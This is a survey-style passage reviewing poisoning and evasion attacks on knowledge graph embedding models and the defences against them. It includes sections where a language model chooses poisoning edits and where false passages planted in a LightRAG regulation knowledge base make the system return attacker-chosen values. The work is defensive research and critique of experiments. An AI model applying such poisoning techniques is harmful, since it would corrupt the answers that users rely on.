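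Taking the most extreme of six runs also exaggerates the effect. If six runs differ only by noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the worst of them will on average fall about 2.5 points below the mean. The total of 5,082 counts each setting once, so the size of the noise can't be estimated from repeated seeds. For some models it must be large. When 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of the facts in FB15k-237 were deleted, Keci's losses were 10%, 8%, 24%, 12% and 61%. The 61% loss looks more like the result of a failed training run than of removing a tenth of the facts.

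Matching results in two tables cast doubt on the largest losses. The deletion table for edits chosen by the model's own margins and the one for edits chosen by other models agree to the decimal in 17 cells with non-zero losses, including DistMult's 24.7% on UMLS, the biggest loss on that graph, and Keci's 61% on FB15k-237. Two ways of choosing facts would seldom produce identical losses, but random deletion doesn't depend on any model's margins. The tables therefore probably share one random run, which did the most damage in most of these cells. If the choice of facts made no difference, that run would be the most damaging of the 11 different runs in about 19 of the 210 cells.

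The second set of runs also contains the best evidence that the choice of facts to delete matters. In these runs, the attacker ranks the facts by their margins under each of several other models, then averages the ranks. On WN18RR, this lowered DistMult's MRR by 7.5%, 13.9%, 19.7%, 25.8% and 30.6% as the budget grew, a steady rise that is unlikely to be noise. In the runs that used DistMult's own margins, the largest loss at a 10% budget was 17.9%. Random deletion was one of the six variants compared there, so the averaged ranking lowered MRR by at least 12 percentage points more than that random run did. An attacker who can't query the target model may not be at a disadvantage.

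In *When Confidence Turns Against You*, Memariani and colleagues tested an attack that corrupts facts from one of ten score bands. They used a stronger design, with six seeds per setting and a paired t-test against random edits. On KINSHIP, UMLS and FB15k-237, the attack did significantly more damage than random edits mostly when it used the bands above the middle, and less often when it used the very top one. This roughly fits the result for margins. On the sparse graphs NELL-995-h100 and WN18RR, the significant extra damage came more often from the lower bands, perhaps because a fact that the model fits badly may still be one of the few about its entities. With about 1,200 comparisons, a few dozen would look significant by chance, but chance wouldn't cluster them in the same bands on three graphs.

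Attacks that targeted a chosen band often did little more damage than random edits. With 6% of UMLS edited, random edits cut DistMult's MRR by 14.7%, and the most damaging band cut it by 16.5%. Memariani and colleagues did not compare their attack with the rule-based one, whose code was not public.

The regions also mean different things in different models. On FB15k-237, the average margin was 10.7 for MuRE and −1.7 for RotatE, so on average RotatE scored training facts below the boundary set by those facts' strongest rivals. Memariani and colleagues warn that a low margin is not a sign that a fact is false.

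### Giving doubtful facts less weight

Most defences against false triples were designed for accidental errors, which software often makes when extracting facts from text. According to *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025), about 26% of the facts in the automatically built graph NELL are wrong, or roughly 600,000 triples.

*Does William Shakespeare REALLY Write Hamlet?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2017) keeps every training fact but reduces the influence of doubtful ones on the embeddings. Its method, CKRL, multiplies TransE's loss for each fact by a confidence score, a weighted sum of three parts.

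One part of a fact's confidence starts at 1. During training, it grows by a small constant whenever the fact scores better than a made-up false one by more than the margin γ, and otherwise shrinks by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.9 and a constant of 0.01, ten failures in a row reduce it from 1 to 0.35, and it then needs about 65 successes to recover. True facts can lose confidence too. In the toy example, Warsaw scores only 0.12 better than Paris, so with a γ of 1, Marie Curie's real birthplace would lose weight until training widened the gap beyond 1.

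The other two parts look for paths of at most two steps from the head to the tail. Marie Curie's birth in Warsaw and Warsaw's location in Poland form such a path, which supports (Marie Curie, citizen of, Poland). One part measures how often the path and the relation occur together in the graph, and the other measures how close the sum of the path's relation vectors is to the relation's own vector. Both parts are zero for a fact with no such path, which probably penalises true facts about obscure entities.

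Xie and colleagues tested CKRL on versions of FB15k with different rates of noise. CKRL was better than the methods they compared it with at both finding the false facts and predicting links. They did not test it against an attacker who chooses false facts for their effect on the model's predictions.

The rule-based additions of Zhao and colleagues would be hard for CKRL to resist. Two random entities seldom have a short path between them, so a random false fact gets little support. But the rules in the main experiments have two premises, so every false fact they predict has a two-step path from its head to its tail. Adding thousands of these facts also makes the path and the relation occur together more often, which CKRL uses as evidence. The same weakness probably affects HEAR, a method in the 2025 survey that evaluates a fact by the paths between its entities.

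### Filtering facts out before training

Another option is to detect false facts and remove them. An early attempt was CRIAGE's error detection, which flags the neighbouring fact with the least influence. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested it only on randomly planted errors. Newer filters use a network trained to detect errors. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes CAGED, which treats each triple as a node in a larger graph. CAGED combines an ordinary embedding model with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same item and different vectors to different items. A gate in the network reduces the influence of suspicious triples on their neighbours' vectors.

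*Type Information-Assisted Self-Supervised Knowledge Graph Denoising* (2025) uses compression to detect noisy triples. One function reduces the graph to a small set of fundamental triples, and a second tries to rebuild the whole graph from them. The method gives each possible triple a value in the rebuilt graph and treats a recorded triple as noise if its value is below 0.5. Random errors follow no pattern, so the second function should fail to rebuild them.

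Both filters target errors in general and don't account for an attacker who knows how they work. Such an attacker would add false facts that fit a pattern. A single absurd triple should be easy to catch, but a network can learn to reconstruct a few thousand false birthplaces that all follow the same false rule. Type information would not help either, since the false triple (Marie Curie, born in, Paris) still links a person to a place.

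The findings about margins suggest a filter that would take less work. If removing the lowest-margin facts reduces accuracy only slightly, a defender could drop them all without deciding which are false. Nobody seems to have tested whether an attacker's facts have margins that low. Some may not, because training raises the score of every fact in the graph.

### Softer labels

Another defence, label smoothing, replaces the usual labels of 1 and 0 with values such as 0.95 and 0.05, so the model has no reason to become completely certain of a fact that might be false. In *Link Prediction Under Non-targeted Attacks*, Memariani, Röder and colleagues (2025) ran 8,760 experiments with six models and five graphs to compare ordinary labels with seven softer versions. Some of these versions adjust the smoothing during training when the model seems to be growing overconfident.

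At least one of the softer versions was significantly better than ordinary labels in 41 of 48 groups of runs. With seven comparisons per group, chance alone could produce a significant result in up to about 14 of the 48 groups (30%), so most of the improvements are probably real. The count doesn't measure the size of the gains. Despite the title, the experiments used only random noise, on up to 64% of the data.

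Label smoothing probably does little against false facts that an attacker chooses. For the usual loss, the pull of a training fact on its score is its label minus the probability that the model currently gives it. If the model gives a false fact a probability of 0.2, the pull is 0.8 with an ordinary label and 0.75 with a smoothed one, a reduction of about 6%. Smoothing mostly weakens the pull of facts to which the model already gives a high probability, and it treats true and false facts alike. An attacker could offset the weaker pull with a few more edits.

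### Deletions

Of these methods, only the one based on compression addresses missing facts. Filters can remove false triples and confidence weights can reduce their influence, but neither can restore a fact that an attacker has deleted, and deletions usually did more damage than additions in the experiments above. Training on noisy vectors, as Song and colleagues do, guarantees that an answer will withstand shifts in a trained model's vectors, but not changes to the facts the model learns from.

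The compression method can add facts as well as remove them, because it treats any unrecorded triple with a value of at least 0.5 in the rebuilt graph as a missing fact. This might undo some rule-based deletions, which are designed to remove facts that confident rules predict. Adding the tails with the highest margins could work in a similar way, but Memariani and colleagues tried this only on unattacked graphs. On a poisoned graph, the unrecorded tails that the model scores highest could include the attacker's decoys, and adding them would complete the attack. The edited graphs from *Mind The Margins* are public, so other researchers could use them to test defences against both deletions and additions.

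## Changes to the query and to the text describing entities

The attacks on facts described so far take effect only when someone retrains the model. An attacker who can change a trained model's input can alter its predictions without waiting for retraining. This is possible in systems that answer queries with several conditions and in systems that compute an entity's vector from its name and description.

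### Adding conditions to a query

A query such as (Marie Curie, born in, ?) has so few parts that changing one usually asks a different question. Longer queries leave more room. A security analyst might ask how to stop malware that targets BusyBox, a software package for small devices, and launches DDoS attacks, which flood a server with traffic. As triples, the query is:

- (BusyBox, targeted by, X)
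- (DDoS, launched by, X)
- (X, mitigated by, ?)

Consider the query "What mitigates the malware that targets BusyBox and launches DDoS attacks?" Models for such queries store a vector for each entity, as link prediction models do, and add trained operations. The operation for "targeted by" estimates the malware's vector from the vector of BusyBox, and the one for "launched by" estimates it from the vector of DDoS. Another operation merges the two estimates, and the one for "mitigated by" is then applied to the result. The answer is the entity whose vector is nearest to the output, here a credential reset, the remedy for the malware Mirai.

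Xi, Pang and colleagues (2021, *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*) attacked knowledge graph reasoning systems both by poisoning the graph and by altering the queries. The later version of the study (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023, *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*) uses more graphs and a different method of searching for alterations.

The attacker may only add conditions, by default at most two per query, and the longer query must still be consistent with the graph. An outsider can add conditions indirectly. For example, Brickerbot's developer could make the malware, which permanently disables devices, launch DDoS attacks as well. An analyst who saw those attacks would probably include them in the query.

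In the 2023 version, the search first computes the vector of an imaginary extra condition that would bring the merged estimate as close as possible to the attacker's answer. It then looks for real conditions near that vector by working outwards from the attacker's answer through the graph. If that answer is a credential reset, one step might lead to the malware Miori and the next to remote code execution, a type of attack. The condition added to the query would then be "and launches remote code execution attacks".

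It is debatable whether the altered query keeps its meaning. The attacker's answer satisfies the added condition by construction, but the original query's correct answer may not. The longer query may therefore have no correct answer in the graph, or the attacker's answer may be as good as any. Xi and colleagues score the model against the answer to the original query. That is fair for malware, which needs the same remedy whatever extra behaviour its author adds. It is harder to justify for Freebase, where there is no equivalent of a malware author adding misleading behaviour.

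A simplified model shows why queries with many conditions should be harder to alter. Suppose the merging operation just averaged the estimates from n conditions. Adding a condition whose estimate is b would move the average q to

new average = q + (b − q) / (n + 1)

In the toy example, a shift of 0.071 was enough to make Paris tie with Warsaw. To produce that shift, b must lie about 0.21 from q in the right direction if the query has two conditions, and about 0.57 if it has seven.

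The real systems merge estimates with a trained network, but the 2021 poisoning results show the same pattern. When queries had three, five and seven one-step conditions, poisoning raised the MRR of the attacker's answer by 0.51, 0.37 and 0.23. The evidence on altered queries is mixed, because they reduced NDCG over the top five answers by 0.54, 0.41 and 0.37 but reduced MRR by 0.50 in all three cases.

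### Altered queries compared with poisoned facts

In the 2023 experiments, the attacker targets every query that contains a chosen pattern, such as a vulnerability that affects Google Chrome. The poisoning attack adds at most 100 facts about the entities in the pattern or their neighbours, and each fact must pass a type check. The attacker has a copy of 70% of the graph for threat hunting and 50% elsewhere, and knows the general type of model but not its training queries or exact network.

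Xi and colleagues test attacks that try to make the system give a particular wrong answer and attacks that try to make it give any wrong answer. They call these "targeted" and "untargeted" in 2021 but "backdoor" and "targeted" in 2023. Both are targeted under the definitions used here, because the attacker chooses which queries to attack. The table gives MRR on the chosen queries.

| | No attack | Poisoned facts | Altered queries | Both |
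|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker's answer (higher is worse)** | | | | |
| Vulnerability | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Mitigation | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Diagnosis | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Treatment | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Freebase | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| WordNet | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| **Right answer (lower is worse)** | | | | |
| Vulnerability | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
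| Mitigation | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Diagnosis | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Treatment | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Freebase | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| WordNet | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Two added conditions did more damage than 100 added facts in every row. The budgets aren't equivalent, though, because the attacker fits the conditions to each query, while the same poisoned facts have to work for all queries. Altering a query doesn't affect other queries, and poisoning lowered the MRR of other queries by at most 0.05. Two earlier link prediction attacks, adapted to this task, never raised the attacker's answer above 0.27. Xi and colleagues attribute this to those attacks ignoring the queries in which the pattern appears.

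The 2021 version reached a different conclusion about altered queries. On threat-hunting queries, altering the query could not force a particular answer at all, while poisoning raised that answer's MRR by 0.53 for vulnerabilities. The most likely reason is that the 2021 search stayed near the right answer, while the 2023 search started from the attacker's. The graph and the attacker's answer also changed, so comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the cause, but the failure in 2021 clearly did not prove that the system was robust.

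The attacks depend on the attacker having a good copy of the graph. On the Freebase and WordNet queries, cutting the attacker's share of the facts from 100% to 50% lowered Hits@5 for the attacker's answer by less than 0.15, but below about 30% the attack became much weaker. It also weakened when the attacker's copy used a different type of model, which reduced the combined attack's gain in MRR on vulnerability queries from 0.57 to 0.30. An attacker without a copy might reconstruct one by sending many queries to a public service. Xi and colleagues leave this to future work, and *All Your Knowledge Belongs to Us* (2025) studies how to steal a graph in this way.

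#### Relation queries

The 2021 study is an exception to the lack of attacks on relation queries, although the system it attacks also reads the facts around the two entities. The system predicts how a drug affects a disease, or how a gene affects a drug. The attacker attaches extra properties to the drug in the query. Before any attack, the system ranked the right drug–disease relation first for 68% of the chosen queries. Poisoning the graph with up to 400 facts lowered this to 55%, attaching up to 20 paths to the query lowered it to 30%, and doing both lowered it to 3%. For drug–gene relations, the same three attacks lowered the share from 74% to 59%, 37% and 12%. Drugs with more recorded properties were harder to attack, which fits the averaging argument.

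#### Defences

One defence trains the model, removes the facts that fit its vectors worst, and trains it again. In 2023 tests on vulnerability queries, raising the share of removed facts from 10% to 30% cut Hits@5 for the attacker's answer by 0.23. It cut Hits@5 on ordinary vulnerability queries by almost as much, from 0.93 to 0.72. A basic weakness of this defence is that the attacker uses the same measure of fit, adding the facts that fit best after the intended shift.

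The other defence is adversarial training, which adds altered queries to the training set with their original answers. It can't help against attacks that use only poisoning. In the 2021 version of the study, it helped most when the attacker wanted any wrong answer, but in the 2023 version it was much less effective in that case. The 2021 version also reports that it lowered NDCG on threat-hunting queries by more than 0.19.

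Combining light filtering (1% of facts) with adversarial training removed most of that loss of accuracy. Accuracy on other queries fell by 0.02 for threat hunting and rose by 0.04 for drug–disease relations. But the protection was partial: the combined attack had raised the MRR of its chosen vulnerability by 0.99, and the two defences together reduced that gain by only 0.26.

### Models that compute vectors from text

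A text-based model can rank Warsaw without storing a vector for it. SimKGC, a widely used example, has two language-model encoders. One reads the head's text together with the relation, and the other reads the candidate's text. The score is the cosine similarity of their outputs:

score(h, r, t) = cos(f(text of h, r), g(text of t))

The parameters of f and g are fixed after training, but editing the description of Warsaw still changes the vector that g returns. A system that stores its candidates' vectors for speed uses the new description when it recomputes them, which takes one pass through the network and no training. Bhardwaj rules out evasion because the model answers from stored vectors alone, but that reason doesn't apply here. The edit also affects other queries, as any shift in a candidate's vector does.

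kNN-KGE takes the head's text as input but represents each candidate with a learned vector. KGT5 and GenKGC generate the answer's name word by word, so changing the head's text can change that name.

Models vary widely in how much they depend on text. *Multi-level Shared Knowledge Guided Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2024) reports that removing entity descriptions lowered its model's MRR by 30.7%, while removing names lowered it by 6.9%. The model in *An Open-World Extension to Knowledge Graph Completion Models* (2019) learns a function from text vectors to the vectors of an ordinary embedding model. Learning that function from names alone lowered accuracy by only 2–3%, but by much more when the model used GloVe, an early set of word vectors.

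### Shuffled names and wrong descriptions

In *Does Pre-trained Language Model Actually Infer Unseen Links in Knowledge Graph Completion?*, Sakai, Kamigaito and colleagues (2023) changed the text but not the graph. In one version they swapped names between entities, so that Marie Curie might be called Franklin Medal in every triple and description. In another they replaced names with random strings. Two more versions also corrupted the descriptions, either by attaching them to the wrong entities or by turning them into random characters. Each graph had 13 versions, including the original and variants that changed only entities, relations or descriptions. TransE would score the same on all of them because it doesn't use the text.

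Sakai and colleagues trained SimKGC, kNN-KGE, KGT5 and GenKGC on original and altered versions of WN18RR and FB15k-237, once from a language model's pre-trained weights and once from random weights. Pre-training helped every model on the original text. Renaming the entities lowered the scores, and changing both names and descriptions lowered them further, until the pre-trained models did no better than the randomly initialized ones and sometimes did worse. Changing the relation names made almost no difference. They suggest that the models can often link two entities without considering the relation.

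kNN-KGE reached a Hits@10 of 0.426 on WN18RR after random characters replaced all the text. Zhao and colleagues measured 0.499 for TransE on the intact graph, though with different code. KGT5 failed to learn the renamed WN18RR from pre-trained weights, however long it trained, but did learn it from random weights. Most results come from a single seed, but pilot runs varied by only about 0.02.

Text helps models partly because they can copy answers from it. In WN18RR, the description of the entity in the query contains the answer for 15.3% of test triples, compared with 4.5% in FB15k-237. A model can solve these by finding the name in the text. An attacker who can edit descriptions could exploit this copying by adding "Paris" to Marie Curie's, though Sakai and colleagues don't test this. They retrained every model on its altered text, so their results show how much the models rely on text,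 not how easily an edit misleads a model that is already trained.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model for Knowledge Graph Completion via Structure-Aware Alignment-Tuning*, ran a smaller test with wrong descriptions. Their system, SAT, uses the opening paragraph of each entity's Wikipedia page as its description. It first trains a graph encoder to give each entity a vector close to that of its description. The 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 2 then answers queries with the help of those vectors. Liu and colleagues replaced some descriptions with random others and also tried using names alone.

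| Text used | FB15k-237N, Hits@1 | FB15k-237N, MRR | CoDEx-S, Hits@1 | CoDEx-S, MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct paragraphs | 0.386 | 0.440 | 0.453 | 0.481 |
| 5% wrong | 0.364 | 0.423 | 0.420 | 0.447 |
| 10% wrong | 0.328 | 0.397 | 0.372 | 0.413 |
| Names only | 0.351 | 0.405 | 0.395 | 0.432 |

The table suggests that SAT handles wrong text less well than Liu and colleagues conclude. They say it copes with moderate noise because an entity's neighbours compensate. With 10% of the paragraphs wrong, SAT did worse on all four measures than with no paragraphs at all. Hits@1 fell by 15% on FB15k-237N and by 18% on CoDEx-S. If one entity in ten has the wrong paragraph, about 19% of triples have a wrong paragraph at one or both ends, so the loss is almost as large as if SAT had failed on every such triple.

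The descriptions shape SAT's vectors during training, so replacing them is closer to poisoning than to evasion. The replacements were also random, whereas an attacker would choose the entities and the wording. A direct test of evasion would be to freeze a model such as SimKGC, use a search algorithm to edit a few words in one description, and record how often the right answer is no longer ranked first. None of these studies includes such a test.

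### Language models that choose the edits

Language models can also choose the edits in an ordinary poisoning attack on TransE or DistMult. The attacker needs the training graph and the names of its entities, but no access to the model under attack. The idea is that a language model can tell which facts support each other from what they mean.

Yang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind DistMult) built an early version, PLM-Attack. According to Li and colleagues, it uses a pre-trained language model to turn each triple into a vector, adds information about the graph's structure from random walks, and picks the triple that seems to influence the target most.

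In Li and colleagues' own attack, LLMAtKGE, a language model chooses an edit from a multiple-choice list. The prompt contains the target, the candidate edits, a worked example and sometimes descriptions of the entities. Dense graphs offer too many candidates, so a filter first shortens the list. For deletions, it compares vectors of the neighbouring triples with the target's, using a language model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned to recognise true triples. For additions, it proposes well-connected entities two or three links from the target, and the attack puts the chosen one into an existing fact.

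They compared LLMAtKGE with PLM-Attack and the older attacks they had rerun. The table shows MRR on the targets after one deletion per target. Before any edit, the MRR was 1.00. "Rules" is the rule-based attack of Betz and colleagues.

| | Random | Influence function | Rules | PLM-Attack | LLMAtKGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WN18RR** | | | | | |
| DistMult | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
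| ComplEx | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| ConvE | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| TransE | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| **FB15k-237** | | | | | |
| DistMult | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| ComplEx | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| ConvE | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| TransE | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

LLMAtKGE was clearly the strongest attack on three of the four models on WN18RR. On FB15k-237, it barely beat random deletion against DistMult, and most gaps between the chosen attacks were small enough that variation from retraining could explain them. Additions were again weak. On WN18RR, the rule-based attack lowered ComplEx's score to 0.82, while LLMAtKGE lowered it to 0.91.

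Li and colleagues say that their method, LLMAtKGE, beats PLM-Attack, which they call the strongest competitor, in most cases. It does so in 12 of the 16 comparisons of MRR, including those for additions. Against the better of PLM-Attack and the rule-based attack in each comparison, LLMAtKGE wins 8 and ties 1. The rule-based attack uses no language model.

The WN18RR results also combine two prompts, since the figures for DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE match the runs without entity descriptions and the figure for TransE matches the run with them. Without descriptions, TransE's MRR was 0.73, the same as after random deletions. An attacker who doesn't know which model is in use couldn't pick the better prompt for it. If every run used descriptions, LLMAtKGE would still lead on the other three models, with MRRs of 0.22, 0.23 and 0.16.

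Part of the advantage on WN18RR may come from pre-training, since Li and colleagues suggest that the language model had already learned much of WordNet's vocabulary then. The most effective deletion on this dataset is also often just the target's reversed copy, which simpler methods such as cosine similarity find too.

LLMAtKGE also generates explanations for its choices, which Li and colleagues present as its main benefit. In the example of "feverish" and "pyrexia", the language model correctly picks the target's reversed copy, but it rejects another candidate by misreading (pyrexia, hypernym, symptom) to mean that symptoms are a kind of fever, when the triple means that fever is a kind of symptom. Nobody has tested whether the explanations match what the attacked model relies on.

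Li and colleagues don't include *MaSS*, the 2023 attack that adds chains of type-correct facts, although it also makes its edits look sensible. *MaSS* is designed to make a model predict a chosen false fact, so its success rate would not be comparable with a fall in the MRR of true facts.

### Language models that answer from a graph

When a language model answers questions using facts retrieved from a graph, an attacker can tamper with the graph or with the text behind it. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) compared the two routes on LightRAG, software that retrieves both text passages and a graph extracted from them. The documents were UK building regulations, and each of the 150 test questions asked for something the rules specify, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. Planting five false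 passages per question made the system give the attacker's value for 33 questions, while using the same budget to poison relations shared by several questions did so for 22. The thesis had predicted that the graph would be easier to attack, but the difference could be due to chance. A filter that admitted only passages from registered documents caused no measurable loss of accuracy on clean data, but it did not inspect the descriptions of entities and relations in the graph. In 14 of 16 cases, the wording of an excluded document still reached the language model through these descriptions. Adding a check of each answer against its cited evidence also stopped most attacks, but mainly because the system then refused to answer 69–80% of the poisoned questions, and accuracy on clean data fell by up to 74 percentage points.

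## Why link prediction is used to study robustness

Link prediction is a convenient task for studying attacks because every test query has a recorded answer, and the answer's rank can be used to measure partial damage, such as a fall from first place to fourth. Each edit is a fact that a person can read and check, and the models are small enough to retrain after a set of edits. Many relations also follow known logical patterns, so a researcher can often work out in advance what an edit should do. Each of these advantages holds only in part, which helps explain why some of the experiments above are hard to compare.

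### Recorded answers in an incomplete graph

The evaluation counts an answer as wrong if the graph does not record it, but graphs omit many true facts. *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption* (2022) describes a query whose answers are sports. A model ranked four other sports above both recorded answers, so its MRR on the query was 20%. All four were also correct, and adding them to the recorded answers raised the MRR to 82%.

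Correct answers that the evaluation marks wrong seem to be common. Human annotators checked a random sample of 100 top-ranked answers that had been marked wrong for the text-based model in *SimKGC* (2022). They judged 49% correct and 34% wrong, and could not decide on the rest. They judged 74% correct for head queries and 24% for tail queries, probably because a head query such as (?, born in, Warsaw) has many right answers.

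Shirvani-Mahdavi, Akrami and Li (2025), in *On Large-Scale Evaluation of Embedding Models for Knowledge Graph Completion*, estimated how much MRR falls when true answers missing from a graph are counted as wrong. They trained four models on a random 10% of a large Freebase graph. MRR was 4% to 7% higher when they filtered out every other true answer in the full graph instead of only those in the 10%. Freebase is itself incomplete, so the real underestimate is probably larger.

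A true fact missing from the test labels mostly cancels out of the comparison if it counts as an error both before and after an attack, but it can distort the result when the attack changes the top answer. For example, if the labels omit Marie Curie's Nobel Prize in Chemistry and an edit lifts it above her prize in Physics, the evaluation records a successful attack, although the new top answer is true. *Re-thinking Knowledge Graph Completion Evaluation from an Information Retrieval Perspective* (2022) warns that incomplete test labels can mislead comparisons between models, and the same could happen with comparisons between attacks. With 100 targets, a person could check every new top answer by hand.

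The evaluation also misses some kinds of damage. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues give the example of (James Ivory, director/film, A Room With A View). One test query is for the film's director and the other is for Ivory's films, so neither compares the true triple with its reversal, in which the film directs Ivory. Test queries also come from true facts, so the relation always applies to the entity. An attack that made a model give a high score to the claim that the Franklin Medal was born in Paris would not change the MRR.

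### What a rank measures

A rank is more informative than a right-or-wrong label, but it isn't a probability. Zhu, Potyka and colleagues point out in *Conformalized Answer Set Prediction for Knowledge Graph Embedding* that a lower-ranked answer is not necessarily less likely to be true.

Which attack appears more damaging can also depend on how ranks are averaged. Lonardi and colleagues imagine two targets that both start in second place. One attack moves both to third, and another leaves one in second and moves the other to fourth. Both attacks lower the targets by two places in total, but MRR falls to 0.33 under the first and 0.38 under the second.

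An average score can hide damage to predictions about rare entities and relations. *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Moon, Kang and Ko, 2026) compared RotatE with RNNLogic on test facts grouped by popularity. RotatE did better in most groups, but RNNLogic had the higher overall MRR. A single edit should move the embeddings of rare entities furthest, so an untargeted attack could ruin predictions about them without much effect on the average.

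### Edits that nobody could make

Readable edits are useful because a person can see that (Al Jazira Club, plays for, Violante Bavaria) is absurd. But a triple in the Freebase benchmarks may not correspond to anything an editor could change. Freebase uses an extra "mediator" node to record an event with several participants, such as an award with its winner, the winning work and the ceremony. FB15k and FB15k-237 drop these nodes and link the participants directly. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues describe a similar conversion in which every pair of participants gets its own triple, so an event with four participants becomes six triples.

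Deleting the event from Freebase would remove all six triples, while an attack with a budget of one triple leaves five related facts in place. Such remaining facts may be some of the backup evidence that makes single deletions fail on FB15k-237. Counting the budget in source edits instead of triples would be more realistic.

### Retraining is cheap only on small graphs

In 2017, Dettmers and colleagues trained a convolutional model on FB15k at 45 seconds per pass, so 100 passes would have taken 75 minutes. At that speed, researchers can do thousands of training runs, and Memariani and colleagues did 5,082. But an attacker could add any of 3.4 million triples to one head entity in FB15k-237, and testing each with its own run would take almost 500 years at the same speed.

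Real graphs are also much larger than the benchmarks. Dettmers and colleagues calculate that DistMult with 200 numbers per entity would need 33 GB for its parameters on all of Freebase. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues report that models' scores and rankings both differ between small and large graphs. A robustness ranking from FB15k-237 may therefore not hold at full scale.

### Logical patterns and leaked answers

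Logical patterns make the effects of some attacks predictable, such as the symmetry attack on DistMult. The effects are harder to predict for other models. For example, composition attacks improved TransE's performance on WN18RR.

Patterns have also made some benchmarks much too easy. Freebase stored many facts twice, once in each direction, and WordNet does the same with relations such as "hypernym" (a broader term) and "hyponym" (a narrower one). In FB15k and WN18, one triple of a pair often ended up in the training data and the other in the test data. A model trained on (cat, hypernym, feline) can answer (feline, hyponym, ?) just by learning that the relations are inverses. *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* found the reversed triple in the training data for 70% of FB15k's test triples and 93% of WN18's.

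Dettmers and colleagues measured the effect with a program that only looks up reversed triples. It searches the training data for pairs of relations that nearly always reverse each other. For each test triple, it looks for a reversed match and assigns a random rank if it finds none. The table compares its MRR with that of three embedding models.

| | WN18 | FB15k | WN18RR | FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
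| Reverse lookup | 0.963 | 0.660 | 0.35 | 0.010 |
| DistMult | 0.822 | 0.654 | 0.43 | 0.241 |
| ComplEx | 0.941 | 0.692 | 0.44 | 0.247 |
| ConvE | 0.943 | 0.657 | 0.43 | 0.325 |

The lookup beat all three models on WN18 but was almost useless on FB15k-237. It still worked for about a third of the queries in WN18RR because that graph kept two-way relations such as "similar to".

Leakage makes models look both accurate and fragile, because deleting one triple removes the only evidence a prediction needs. CRIAGE's tests use WN18, which has this problem, and its other large graph, YAGO3-10, has a related flaw. *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* reports that two near-duplicate relations, "is affiliated to" and "plays for", account for more than 63% of YAGO3-10's test set. RotatE's MRR was 0.612 on these two relations and 0.304 on the others.

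A leaky graph can still help researchers check an attack, because any good deletion attack should find the reversed copy of its target. Results on WN18RR would be clearer if researchers reported targets with a reversed copy separately from targets without one.

### Retraining with another seed

Zhu, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Multiplicity of Knowledge Graph Embeddings in Link Prediction*, measured how much predictions change when the data stay the same. They tuned six models and retrained each with new seeds, keeping ten versions whose Hits@10 was at most one percentage point below the tuned model's. A version conflicts with the tuned model on a query if only one of them ranks the right answer in the top ten. The table gives the percentage of test queries on which at least one of the ten versions conflicted with the tuned model, and the percentage for the version that conflicted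 most.

| | WN18RR, any version | WN18RR, worst version | FB15k-237, any version | FB15k-237, worst version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 7.6 | 3.4 | 38.5 | 14.5 |
| RotatE | 19.5 | 7.4 | 16.3 | 6.4 |
| RESCAL | 24.8 | 9.5 | 37.5 | 14.0 |
| DistMult | 16.9 | 6.8 | 32.0 | 12.0 |
| ComplEx | 21.7 | 8.5 | 30.8 | 11.6 |
| ConvE | 22.2 | 8.8 | 34.0 | 13.0 |

The paper's headline range of 8% to 39% comes from the "any version" columns. The "worst version" columns are a better guide for attack experiments, which usually compare one model before the edits with one after. Over a whole test set, the right answers that enter the top ten roughly balance those that leave it, so Hits@10 hardly changes. Targets that one run ranked first can only stay there or fall in another run, so no gains offset their losses.

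Conflicts were more common for rare relations. The rank correlation between a relation's frequency and its share of conflicting queries was −0.35, compared with −0.11 for entities. Rare relations are probably also the easiest to attack, so an experiment on them would need especially careful controls.

Méroué and colleagues compared the answers from different runs, whether or not they were correct. For most combinations of model and graph, two runs gave different top answers to about 40% of queries, but TransE gave the same top answer at least 80% of the time. This seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, who found the most conflicts for TransE on FB15k-237, but the two groups used different code and measured different things. A model can also be stable because it repeats the same mistake, as TransE may do on WN18RR when it returns the query's own head.

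Even MRR can vary considerably between runs. Across five seeds, RotatE's MRR on WN18RR had a mean of 0.326 and a standard deviation of 0.039, or 12% of the mean. With that setup, a 12% loss from an untargeted attack in a single run could easily be due to the seed. Fixing the seed doesn't remove this variation if the hardware changes. Méroué and colleagues trained models with identical seeds on five types of graphics card, and the predictions differed about as much as they did with different seeds.

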